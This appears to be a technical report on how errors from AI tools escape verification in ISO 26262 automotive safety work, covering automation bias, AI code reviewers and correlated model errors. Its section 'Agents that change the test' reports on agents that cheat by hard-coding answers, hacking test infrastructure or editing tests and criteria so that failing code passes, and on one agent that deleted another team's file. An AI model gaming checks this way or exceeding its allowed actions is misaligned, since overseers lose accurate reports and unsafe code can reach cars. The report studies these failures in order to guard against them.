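| Final assessment | Evidence with the standard | Mostly blind | Mostly blind |

A programmer may still catch the error if they happen to know that 500 milliseconds is far too long. Safety validation helps in either case only if someone cuts the wheel-speed signal during hard braking.

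Two checks can reveal the wrong requirement. If each check has a d of 0.6, 16% of such errors escape. Four checks can reveal the wrong code, so only 2.6% of those errors escape, although the model makes them months later. Counting all eight checks for the requirement would give an escape rate of 0.07%, more than 200 times too low.

Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, match errors to checks in this way when they classify tools under ISO 26262. In one of their examples, a program that packs software files into an archive for release might corrupt a file's contents or its properties, such as its date. Comparing the contents before and after packing reveals corrupted contents, but detecting corrupted properties requires comparing the two file listings. An analyst who recorded only "file corrupted" could wrongly conclude that one check detects both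 errors.

A check can also miss errors because of the test equipment. *A Field Study on the Elicitation and Classification of Defects for Defect Models*, a 2016 interview study that includes a supplier of mainly automotive software, lists test environments that lacked some of the components to be tested. Some defects could therefore be found only in the production environment.

An early use of AI can be worse than a late one, even though more checks follow it, if those checks cannot detect some of its errors. Suppose later checks cannot detect half of the errors a model makes in requirements. Four checks then miss 51% of the requirements errors, while a late coding error that the one remaining check can detect has a 40% chance of escaping. With the same checks, the early use is worse whenever c, the share of requirements errors that later checks cannot detect, exceeds about 0.38.

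The four-step argument still holds for the same error, since a requirement error with a c of 0.5 and only one check left would escape 70% of the time. But AI tools rarely make the same errors early and late, because they describe hazards and write requirements early in a project and mostly produce code, tests and summaries later. Language models may also be especially prone to the early errors that tests can't reveal. Göpfert and colleagues expect AI design systems to overlook latent requirements, which seem obvious to people and are hard to put into words.

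So the rating should depend on how many of the remaining checks can reveal the error, and the date is only a rough guide to that number. A team that rates a use of AI by project phase should first list the errors the tool is likely to make, then cross out the checks that could not reveal them.

### Where software faults arise and where engineers find them

Published data on safety-related software support the objection, although most of the data come from aerospace. *Four Pillars for Improving the Quality of Safety-Critical Software-Reliant Systems* (Feiler, Goodenough and colleagues, 2013) combines several studies from 1981 to 2004. Developers introduced 35% of errors in the requirements and another 35% in the architecture (the overall structure of the system), but 80% of all errors were found only during system integration or later. Even a long list of early checks can therefore catch few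 errors. If requirements errors followed this pattern and went through three equally effective checks before integration, each check would have caught only about 7% of them.

In a NASA study that Feiler and colleagues cite, 33% of requirements errors were missing requirements, 24% were incorrect ones and 21% were incomplete ones. The wrong time limit is an incorrect requirement.

Late tests do find some of these errors. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo, all found during integration and system testing. Most errors within single components arose because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement, and missing requirements contributed to nearly half of these cases. Wrong values in conditions or limits, such as 500 instead of 50,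 had a 73% chance of being safety-related. Integration tests can expose such faults because they run the software with real hardware, which may not behave as the specification assumes. Setting c at 1 for every requirements error would therefore be wrong.

Other requirements errors survive even these tests. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) studied problem reports from the Mars rovers before launch and from seven other spacecraft in flight. Missing or incomplete requirements accounted for 46 of the 218 flight-software problems in testing (21%) and 11 of the 44 critical ones in flight (25%). The difference is too small to mean much, but testing hadn't eliminated this kind of error. In seven of the 11 flight cases, the software needed a new requirement for an unusual event. One spacecraft temporarily had difficulty determining its position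 because of a cloud of debris.

Lutz and Mikulski also found 26 test reports in which correct software surprised the tester, the project changed nothing, and the same misunderstanding could have recurred in flight. In one test, engineers sent commands to a unit that was switched off and expected it to reject them, but it carried them out after restarting, as specified. A person may find a specified behaviour odd and ask whether the specification is right, but an AI tool that only compares test results with expected values will record a pass. Replacing the tester with such a tool can therefore raise c even if the tool never misreads a result.

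Incidents in industry show a similar pattern. *Out of control* (2003), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses an analysis of 34 incidents involving control-system failures that was first published in 1995. Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of the incidents, compared with 15% for design and implementation, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. These figures don't measure how often errors escape later checks, because the share for specification would also be high if specification errors were simply very common.

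Bloomfield and Guerra's model separates how often developers make each kind of fault from how well barriers stop it from reaching users. It predicted that requirements faults would dominate among those that reach users, since the barriers were about ten times less effective against them than against design and code faults. The evidence is thin, because it comes mainly from one project with about 1,500 lines of code, and most of the outside data sets used to calibrate the model left out requirements errors.

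No comparable figures exist for AI-written requirements in cars. Even for conventional work, *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) reports that accident databases rarely recorded software faults and specification errors in a useful way. It quotes one expert who thought the hidden number of software-related incidents was probably much larger than the known number. A car company could estimate c from the faults that reached its customers by working out which of the original checks could have revealed each one. This estimate would be too high for errors in general, because it leaves out the errors the checks caught, but it would show which errors each check cannot detect.

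### Late changes under release pressure

Suppose the final vehicle tests show that the antilock function switches off too easily on cobblestones. Two weeks before release, an engineer asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent changes how the software evaluates old wheel-speed readings, which introduces a new fault.

The probability that this fault escapes depends on which checks the team repeats. If the new code goes through code review, unit tests, integration tests and vehicle tests again, any of the four can reveal the fault, and the escape probability is 2.6%, the same as for code from the first month. If the team skips the tests for lack of time and one colleague just looks at the change and approves it, the probability is 40%.

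Bloomfield and Guerra suggest that stress on a project might both increase the number of faults and make reviews less effective. In a hypothetical example, a tool makes 5 errors in a batch of late corrections and a single review catches 60% of them, so 2 remain. If haste doubles the errors to 10 and halves the catch rate to 30%, 7 remain. Careless prompts and missing context could cause the extra errors, and reviewers' tiredness could lower the catch rate.

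In the project that Bloomfield and Guerra reconstructed, the developers modified about 70% of the code after the client revised the requirements. In the second requirements review, the team found 2.00 faults per 100 lines, compared with 0.47 in the first. More faults or a more thorough review could explain the increase. Either way, the team found these faults by repeating the review.

Repeating everything after every small correction is rarely practical, so engineers first carry out an impact analysis to determine what the change could affect and which tests to run again. This is difficult because, as Van Eikema Hommes notes, vehicle software quickly becomes so complex that the consequences of a design change are hard to understand under all conditions.

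A team might also want to give this work to a language model, which can search thousands of files in minutes. But if the model overlooks that stability control uses the same wheel-speed readings, the team will repeat the antilock tests and leave out the stability tests, so no test will catch a fault in stability control. An AI tool that chooses which checks to repeat can therefore be more critical than the one that writes the correction. A conventional program that traces which functions read which signals is a useful safeguard, because it can list the dependencies without relying on the model.

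AI tools also speed up writing changes more than checking them. An agent may produce a correction in ten minutes that would have taken an engineer two days, but a braking test on a wet track takes as long as before. If managers plan the last weeks around the time it takes to write a change, they will end up cutting checks. A team can guard against this by agreeing early in the project, before there is pressure to meet a release date, which checks each type of late change needs.

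### Software updates after the start of production

Companies can still update the software in cars that customers already own, often over a mobile connection. The escape formula applies to these updates too, but it includes only the checks that the company carries out before sending the update. The original safety validation is not one of them, because it tested the old software.

An update to plug-in hybrid Jeep Wranglers shows how quickly an error can then spread. WardsAuto reports that owners began installing the update, described as an infotainment update, on 10 October 2025. Some cars then suddenly lost drive power. FCA US's *Important Safety Recall*, the manufacturer's letter to owners, explains that the update could disturb communication between the telematics box, which connects the car to the outside world, and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. That processor could then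 restart while the car was moving.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October | Owners begin to install the update, which Jeep withdraws soon afterwards |
| 11 October | A Jeep representative warns owners on an internet forum not to install it |
| 14 October | The US regulator tells the manufacturer of more than 200 complaints, and the manufacturer opens a safety investigation |
| 16 October | The manufacturer concludes that the cars have a safety defect |
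| 17 October | It decides to recall more than 24,000 cars |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) confirms the events of 14 October. The manufacturer knew of no accidents or injuries, and there is no sign that an AI tool played a part.

The case shows why teams using AI tools should not judge an update only by the part of the car it is meant for. If infotainment code written by a model can affect messages to the drive system, the drive system's requirements apply, with their higher ASIL, even though a team might consider the code harmless because a frozen map display injures nobody. The checks must also include a test of both units running together, since testing each separately may never reveal the fault.

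The repair is also a late change, and the pressure is greater than before release because people are driving the defective cars. Within days, the Jeep manufacturer made a temporary correction in the computer systems that communicate with the vehicles, while it continued to develop a permanent one. An AI tool that drafts such a correction may save hours, but its output needs the same checks as the update that went wrong. In other industries, changes to systems already in service were the primary cause of 20% of the incidents in the HSE guide, a larger share than design and implementation.

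Companies can put fewer people in danger by sending an update to a small group of cars first. Suppose a fault stops 1 car in 100 on the first day. If 240 cars receive the update, there is a 91% chance that at least one of them shows the fault before the other 23,760 get it. For a fault that affects 1 car in 10,000, the chance is only about 2%, so a first day without failures is little evidence against rare faults. A staged release doesn't lower the escape probability, because a fault that stops one of the first 240 cars has already reached the road. The company still has to do its checking before the first car receives the update.

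## How well people and AI reviewers catch errors in AI output

The escape formula uses a catch rate for every check, and the 60% in the examples so far is an assumption. Most safety arguments for AI tools depend on a person checking the output. As of December 2026, no controlled study appears to have measured how many errors engineers catch in AI-written requirements or hazard analyses. The closest evidence is on doctors who work with AI advice and programmers who review code.

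### How often experts follow wrong advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by changing a correct limit of 50 milliseconds to 500 because an AI reviewer recommended it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the tool did not flag. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, both also occurred with older automation in settings such as aviation, and the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

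Experts seem to resist automation bias better than laypeople. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker bias or none. That is encouraging for safety engineers, although they may become more prone to the bias when they review hundreds of requirements in a day.

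In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure made the estimates less accurate but did not make the harmful changes more frequent.

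In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists read the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Of 5,264 readings with AI, 477 corrected a wrong diagnosis and 32 made a diagnosis worse. Only 12 readings (0.2%) met the strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's mistake.

That figure is low partly because the AI was wrong in only 120 readings. In 12 of those (10%), pathologists who were right without the AI adopted its mistake. A company that classifies a tool under ISO 26262 needs the 10% figure, because the TD rating concerns what happens after the tool has made an error. The share of AI errors that the pathologists missed may be higher, since the 12 cases exclude those that a pathologist got wrong both with and without the AI.

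A person using a good AI tool won't necessarily do better than the tool alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In one, access to GPT-4 made no statistically significant difference to the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the two later trials, AI helped the doctors, but they did not automatically outperform the AI alone. Presumably the doctors overruled some of the AI's correct answers.

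People may well miss more errors in safety analyses than these figures suggest. Pathologists can see the evidence on the slide, but when a HARA omits a hazard, the reviewer has no entry to check.

### When code arrives faster than people can read it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The developers met this goal ten months later. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

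| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment, which roughly doubled. A reviewer may read the code carefully before approving it without comment, but nobody can tell afterwards whether they did.

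Reviewers read AI-written code at least as closely as other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first review to the merge. Review of all code became less thorough because there was too much to read.

Despite this, developers did not later revert, or undo, a larger share of changes. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reverts miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems. A developer reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change. Customer-support software is in constant use, so many faults show up quickly. The wrong time limit in the brake software shows up only when a wheel-speed signal fails during hard braking, which may be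 years after the car leaves the factory.

The revert rate can stay stable while the number of hidden faults grows. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 20 obvious faults, which developers revert, and 2 hidden ones. Output then doubles and reviews become superficial, so 2,000 changes contain 40 obvious faults, which developers also revert, and 20 hidden ones. The revert rate is still 2%, but there are ten times as many hidden faults. A stable revert rate is therefore weak evidence in a safety case about hidden faults, which matter most.

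Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the projects of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after accounting for who contributed the changes. Among people who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already lower than that of other contributors in early 2024, at about 50%, so the agents explain only part of the difference.

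A project that follows ISO 26262 can't simply skip its required reviews, so reviewers would still sign about the same share of work products, but the share that someone has read closely could fall a lot without anyone noticing.

### How good AI reviewers are

A company without enough human reviewers can have a second model check the first model's output. Two large tests from late 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how well this works.

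Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave AI reviewers 1,000 code changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that people had later confirmed. A bug counted as found if it was among a reviewer's top five findings. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9%, up from 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. It found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after accepting the change, many of which had got past a human reviewer.

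*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested how well ten models judge whether finished code is correct. Each model saw 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong, and the models were right 53% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while strict models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The ten included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both newer than the best model in the other test.

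The tests measure different things. Yang and colleagues allowed five guesses and did not penalize false alarms, whereas Cuadron and Gupta asked for a single verdict. The wrong code in Cuadron and Gupta's test was also harder to spot, because an agent had already submitted all of it as finished. Real reviewers face the same difficulty, since the agent has usually fixed the mistakes it can detect before they see the code.

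An AI reviewer can therefore be a useful source of hints even if its approval means little. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pieces of code are wrong, and a reviewer accepts 95% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The best model in the BOBA test told correct and wrong code apart about this well. The reviewer then accepts about 943 pieces, of which 40 are wrong. The share of wrong code is 4.2% among the accepted pieces, compared with 5% before the review.

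Car companies will probably also get worse results than the open-source figures suggest. On 800 changes from one large company's private code, the AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to bugs that a reviewer can confirm only with knowledge of the wider project. The mistake with the 50-millisecond limit is one such bug, because nothing in the code itself shows that 500 is wrong. Some reviewers also trusted misleading comments in the code, and they seldom ran it. Even Claude Opus 5 ran code in fewer than one in ten steps.

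Giving the AI's findings to a human reviewer does not always improve the review. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The AI's comments had redirected their attention. This is a concern for tools like NVIDIA's requirements reviewer, which relies on engineers to find what it misses. Other research is more favourable. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), AI critics caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported some that did not exist, and a person working with the critic reported fewer of these false bugs than the critic did alone.

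An AI review can also fail without anyone noticing. In the experiments for *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), 14 reviews crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output, and the original scoring counted them as reviews with no findings. The researchers discovered this in an audit and excluded the 14. In a car project, a requirement whose review crashed could look like one that passed. A simple safeguard is a conventional program that checks that the reviewer returned a complete result for every requirement.

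### Why a second model misses the same errors

Two models can share errors because their developers trained them on much the same text. If public code often uses a timeout of 500 milliseconds, both may treat that number as normal. Models also share errors when they receive the same incomplete input. If the safety goal is missing from the documents, neither can check the requirement against it.

Two runs of one model have even more in common. If a model misses a random 10% of defects on each run, two runs together miss only 1%, but if it misses the same defects every time, they still miss 10%. The actual figure is usually in between. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports that combining several passes helps, but it also cites earlier findings that a model asked to correct itself without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve and can get worse.

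The results of self-review vary. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models recognised 70 of 89 provable security flaws in code they had written. All the code was flawed, so the experiment didn't measure false alarms. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found opposite results for Claude and Codex when each reviewed its own drafts, probably because one of them checks its work more thoroughly while writing, which leaves less for a review to find. Some reviews broke working code by tidying up a delicate special case.

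Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two reviewers both miss an error:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two reviewers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. When ρ is 0, the reviewers miss errors independently and only the first term remains. When ρ is 1, they miss exactly the same errors.

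Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on simple factual claims and looked at how often two models both accepted a false one. The correlation for the models' answers was about 0.25. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The table applies these values to two reviewers who each overlook 100 of 1,000 defects:

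| Correlation | Defects that both overlook |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.26 (different families) | 33 |
| 0.36 (same family) | 42 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 100 |

A team that assumes two models miss defects independently would expect 10 shared misses and get three or four times as many. Choosing the second model from another family prevents 9 of these shared misses, but two models from the same family would do equally well if each missed 80 defects instead of 100. In the actual measurements, using different families reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe, and with another type they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A company choosing an AI reviewer should therefore care more about its accuracy than about whether it comes from a different vendor.

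A tool that relies on a vote among several models soon gains little from adding more, because the models tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges. By the usual formula, k judges with correlation ρ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

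The problem may also grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In the same study, a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. None of these measurements involved safety requirements, so the figures for a brake project could be higher or lower.

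Gorbett and colleagues describe a low-effort way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "50 milliseconds is longer than the permitted delay" and "50 milliseconds is within the permitted delay". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their tests on models' answers, this method revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It can't reveal the rest, because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one doesn't contradict itself.

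### Agents that change the test

An automated test is a stronger check than a second model's opinion only if the agent can't influence the result. Researchers have documented models that hard-coded answers to programming tasks or tried to hack the test infrastructure to find the functions that would score them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls this cheating, without necessarily implying that the models intend to deceive, and warns that it can mislead users when success is hard to verify.

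Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The results vary enormously:

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a cheating rate of 62.8% for an older model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The scenarios are not from car projects, so the percentages are better for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent would cheat on brake software.

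Even a low rate of test tampering can let many errors through, because an agent has most reason to change a test when its code fails. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 functions, 100 of which are wrong, and unaltered tests catch 90 of those. The other 10 pass along with the 900 correct functions, so 1.1% of the functions that pass are wrong. If the agent edits the tests so that 30 of the 90 failures pass, it has cheated on only 3% of its tasks, but 40 wrong functions now pass, and they make up 4.3% of all passes.

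Tests that an agent writes for itself are a weak check on its code, even when the agent doesn't cheat. In the BOBA experiments, agents regularly submitted wrong code because it had passed their own tests, and these tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

Cheating can also spread among agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% cheated. A team that catches a cheat should therefore also remove it from the records that other agents can read.

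An agent that can't access the test files may still be able to change the criteria its work has to meet. It might raise the permitted braking distance in a configuration file, add a comment that switches off a static analysis warning, or remove a failing function from the list of functions to test. If it can edit the HARA, it could lower a rating to QM so that some of the checks would no longer be required. All these files need write protection, and a person who didn't request the agent's work should approve any changes to them.

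### Checks that don't depend on a reader

Compilers and static analysers apply the same checks to every file, and a test bench measures the same brake pressure however tired the engineer is. These checks therefore don't catch a smaller share of faults when AI doubles the amount of code. People still have to choose the rules and expected values, and they can ignore a warning, but they don't have to spot the fault by reading.

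Cuadron and Gupta tested how much an outside verdict of this kind helps an agent. Agents worked through 280 series of 20 programming tasks, each starting from the code left by the previous task. On their own, they completed 51% of the series. They completed 59% when they had one chance to repair code that failed hidden tests and were told only that verification had failed. One round of feedback that named the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds that didn't. But with repairs, the share of series in which a previously passing test failed rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, so a team has to rerun all the tests after a repair.

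A mathematical proof can cover every input within its scope, which no set of tests can do for a sizable program. Engineers have rarely used proofs for software because writing them took experts years, but language models are changing that. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because a small, trustworthy program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof. The model can try again until the checker accepts one.

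Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so they also cover mistakes that a compiler introduces. During the work, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

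A proof covers only the property someone specified. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs establish that programs won't crash, misuse memory or fail a built-in check when they start from one of 239 entry points. The proofs hold for inputs under 64 megabytes and for a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. They don't establish that the libraries do what their users want.

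A brake routine that waits 500 milliseconds could pass such a proof, because it never crashes. To rule out the error, an engineer has to specify that the routine treats any reading older than 50 milliseconds as missing. If the engineer copies the number from a requirement that wrongly allows 500, the proof will confirm the wrong behaviour. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing specifications. A safety team can then spend less time reading code and more time on a few precise statements about what the code must do. An agent must not be able to edit those statements, because it could weaken them to make the proof easier.

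### Ways to improve human review

Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, so it is one of the better-supported measures, although the evidence comes from outside safety engineering. But the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct judgements. An engineer who wants to change a recorded judgement after seeing the AI's answer should therefore have to give a reason that doesn't refer to the AI. Nobody appears to have tested this extra step on HARAs or requirements.

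*Trusting the Tool* reports that asking the AI to explain its answer can increase over-reliance, but reduces it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. A persuasive paragraph about why a limit of 500 milliseconds is reasonable could therefore lead an engineer to trust it too readily. A link to the exact line of the safety goal that the limit comes from would be more useful, because the engineer can check it in seconds.

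Seeded errors, which a colleague plants in the material on purpose, show how well a review works. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, so the colleague should delete some requirements as well as change some numbers. Afterwards, a program should compare the document with the original to confirm that no planted error remains. Seeding is so far proven only as a way to measure reviews. Researchers already use inserted bugs to test AI reviewers, but there seems to be no study of whether seeding makes human reviewers more attentive.

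Support for limits on volume is indirect. In the study by He and colleagues, where there was no limit, reviewers approved more but wrote no more comments than before. The study did not test whether a limit would have prevented this. Smaller changes would probably help too, since the AI reviewers tested by Yang and colleagues found fewer bugs in large and mixed changes. A team could start by measuring how many requirements an engineer can review in a day before the catch rate for seeded errors drops, and have the AI tool generate no more than that.

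## ASIL: higher stakes and more independent confirmation

The number of an AI tool's errors that a check catches depends on who does the check and how. ISO 26262 bases both partly on the ASIL, requiring stricter methods and more independent reviewers at higher levels. An undetected error can do more damage at a higher ASIL, but fewer errors should go undetected.

In an invented example, a model gets 20 of 1,000 requirements wrong, and every check catches 60% of the errors that reach it. An ASIL A project runs one check, and 8 errors escape. An ASIL D project runs three, and one or two escape (20 × 0.4³ ≈ 1.3). The ASIL D project releases about a sixth as many errors, but any of them might disable the brakes. Nobody can calculate which project is worse off, because the ASIL is only an ordered scale.

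The example also assumes that the extra checks can reveal the errors, which depends on what the standard adds at the higher levels.

### How the methods change from A to D

The standard contains many tables that grade methods by ASIL. Omnex's *ISO 26262:2018 Overview for Functional Safety Engineers* (2019), a set of training slides, reproduces the one for verifying a system design:

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
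|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Walkthrough | Highly recommended | Recommended | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| Simulation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Prototypes and vehicle tests | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Safety analyses of the design | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

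In a walkthrough, the author leads colleagues through the design, while in an inspection, reviewers follow a fixed procedure and check the design against set criteria. The walkthrough is the preferred method at ASIL A, but the standard no longer recommends it from ASIL C upwards. The software part of the standard also becomes stricter at higher ASILs, as with the parallel redundancy that Salay and colleagues describe.

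These methods help against some AI errors. If a model designs brake software that checks the age of a wheel-speed reading only after using the reading, an inspection or a simulation may well reveal the mistake. Neither is likely to reveal a wrong time limit in the requirement. The entries in this table are the same for ASIL C and D, so any extra protection at D has to come from elsewhere.

ISO also allows companies to use methods that are not in a table if they explain why these meet the requirement. A company could therefore propose an AI review in place of a human inspection, even at ASIL D. It would have to argue that the AI review meets the requirement, which is hard when AI reviewers accept much of the wrong code they review.

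Uses of AI therefore can't be ranked by ASIL alone. The ASIL determines how strict the planned checks are, but not how many of the tool's errors they will catch. An ASIL A use can be more exposed to undetected errors than an ASIL D use, because far fewer independent people have to check the result.

### Reviews, audits and assessments

Part 2 of the standard, on the management of functional safety, adds checks by people who stand apart from the work. ISO (2018) distinguishes three of these confirmation measures:

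| Measure | What it examines | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation review | Whether a key work product, such as the HARA, gives convincing evidence of its contribution to safety | Before release | A judgement on that work product |
| Functional safety audit | Whether the team has put the required processes into practice | Before release, and preferably early in the project | A judgement on the processes, with any suggested improvements |
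| Functional safety assessment | Whether the whole system achieves functional safety | In stages during development, ending before release | A recommendation to accept, accept with conditions or reject |

After a rejection, the company has to correct the problems and repeat the assessment. Confirmation measures are in addition to the ordinary verification of each work product, although one review can serve both purposes if the reviewer is independent enough.

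The standard defines four levels of independence:

- I0: the company should carry out the measure, and if it does, someone other than the author must do it.
- I1: the company must carry out the measure, and someone other than the author must do it.
- I2: the reviewer must also come from outside the author's team, which means having a different direct superior.
- I3: the reviewer must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority over the release.

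The required level depends on the work product and usually on the highest ASIL among the system's safety requirements. A dash means the standard has no requirement or recommendation.

| What the reviewer examines | QM | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis of whether the system is new or modified | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| HARA | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Safety plan | – | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
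| Functional safety concept | – | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Technical safety concept | – | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Safety analyses, including dependent failures | – | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Safety case | – | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Integration and test strategy | – | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
| Safety validation specification | – | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
| Processes (functional safety audit) | – | – | I0 | I2 | I3 |
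| Whole system (functional safety assessment) | – | – | I0 | I2 | I3 |

Code and unit tests don't appear in the table. For software, ZVEI lists the relevant confirmation reviews as those covering the software parts of the safety plan, safety analyses, safety concept and safety case. If a model writes the ASIL D routine for old wheel-speed readings, engineers review and test the code, but it gets no separate confirmation review. The 50-millisecond limit does get one because it is part of the technical safety concept, and the reviewer must come from another department. This division makes sense because later tests can reveal wrong code much more easily than a wrong requirement.

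The standard does not require an audit or an assessment at ASIL A, and it only recommends an audit at ASIL B. The audit matters for AI tools because it compares what the team does with what the safety plan commits it to. For example, a company may give a tool TCL1 because two engineers read everything it writes, and an auditor can find out whether they do. At ASIL A, a company that relies on such human review would have to organise the audit voluntarily.

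### Who reviews the evaluation of the AI tool

Guides to clause 11 mention a confirmation review of the tool's evaluation, but the 2018 table has no separate row for tool evaluation or qualification reports. Independent people can come across the tool in two other places.

One confirmation measure is the review of the safety plan. The plan has to cover confidence in software tools where applicable. If the company omits or changes a safety activity because of a tool, the plan must define the change and include the reasons, which ISO expects to take the ASIL into account. A company that replaces a human inspection with an AI review would have to justify the change in this plan.

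The other is the functional safety assessment, which covers every work product that the safety plan requires. But the assessor decides how closely to examine each one, and ISO directs particular attention to those in the table. A two-page report that rates an AI tool TD1, and therefore TCL1, is not in the table. A large amount of ASIL D work could rely on that report without any independent person questioning its claim that engineers will detect the tool's errors. A company can prevent this by asking the reviewer of the safety plan to examine the report in full, which the standard permits but doesn't clearly require.

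ISO lists "objective oriented confirmation measures" among the second edition's main changes since 2011, and these may also affect AI-made evidence. A reviewer may now judge the work by whether it achieves the standard's objectives. This gives companies some room to defend unusual methods, including AI tools, but the result depends more on how well the reviewer understands them. ISO requires companies to ensure that people are competent for their tasks, which for AI-made work should include knowing how language models fail.

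### What an assessor needs to know

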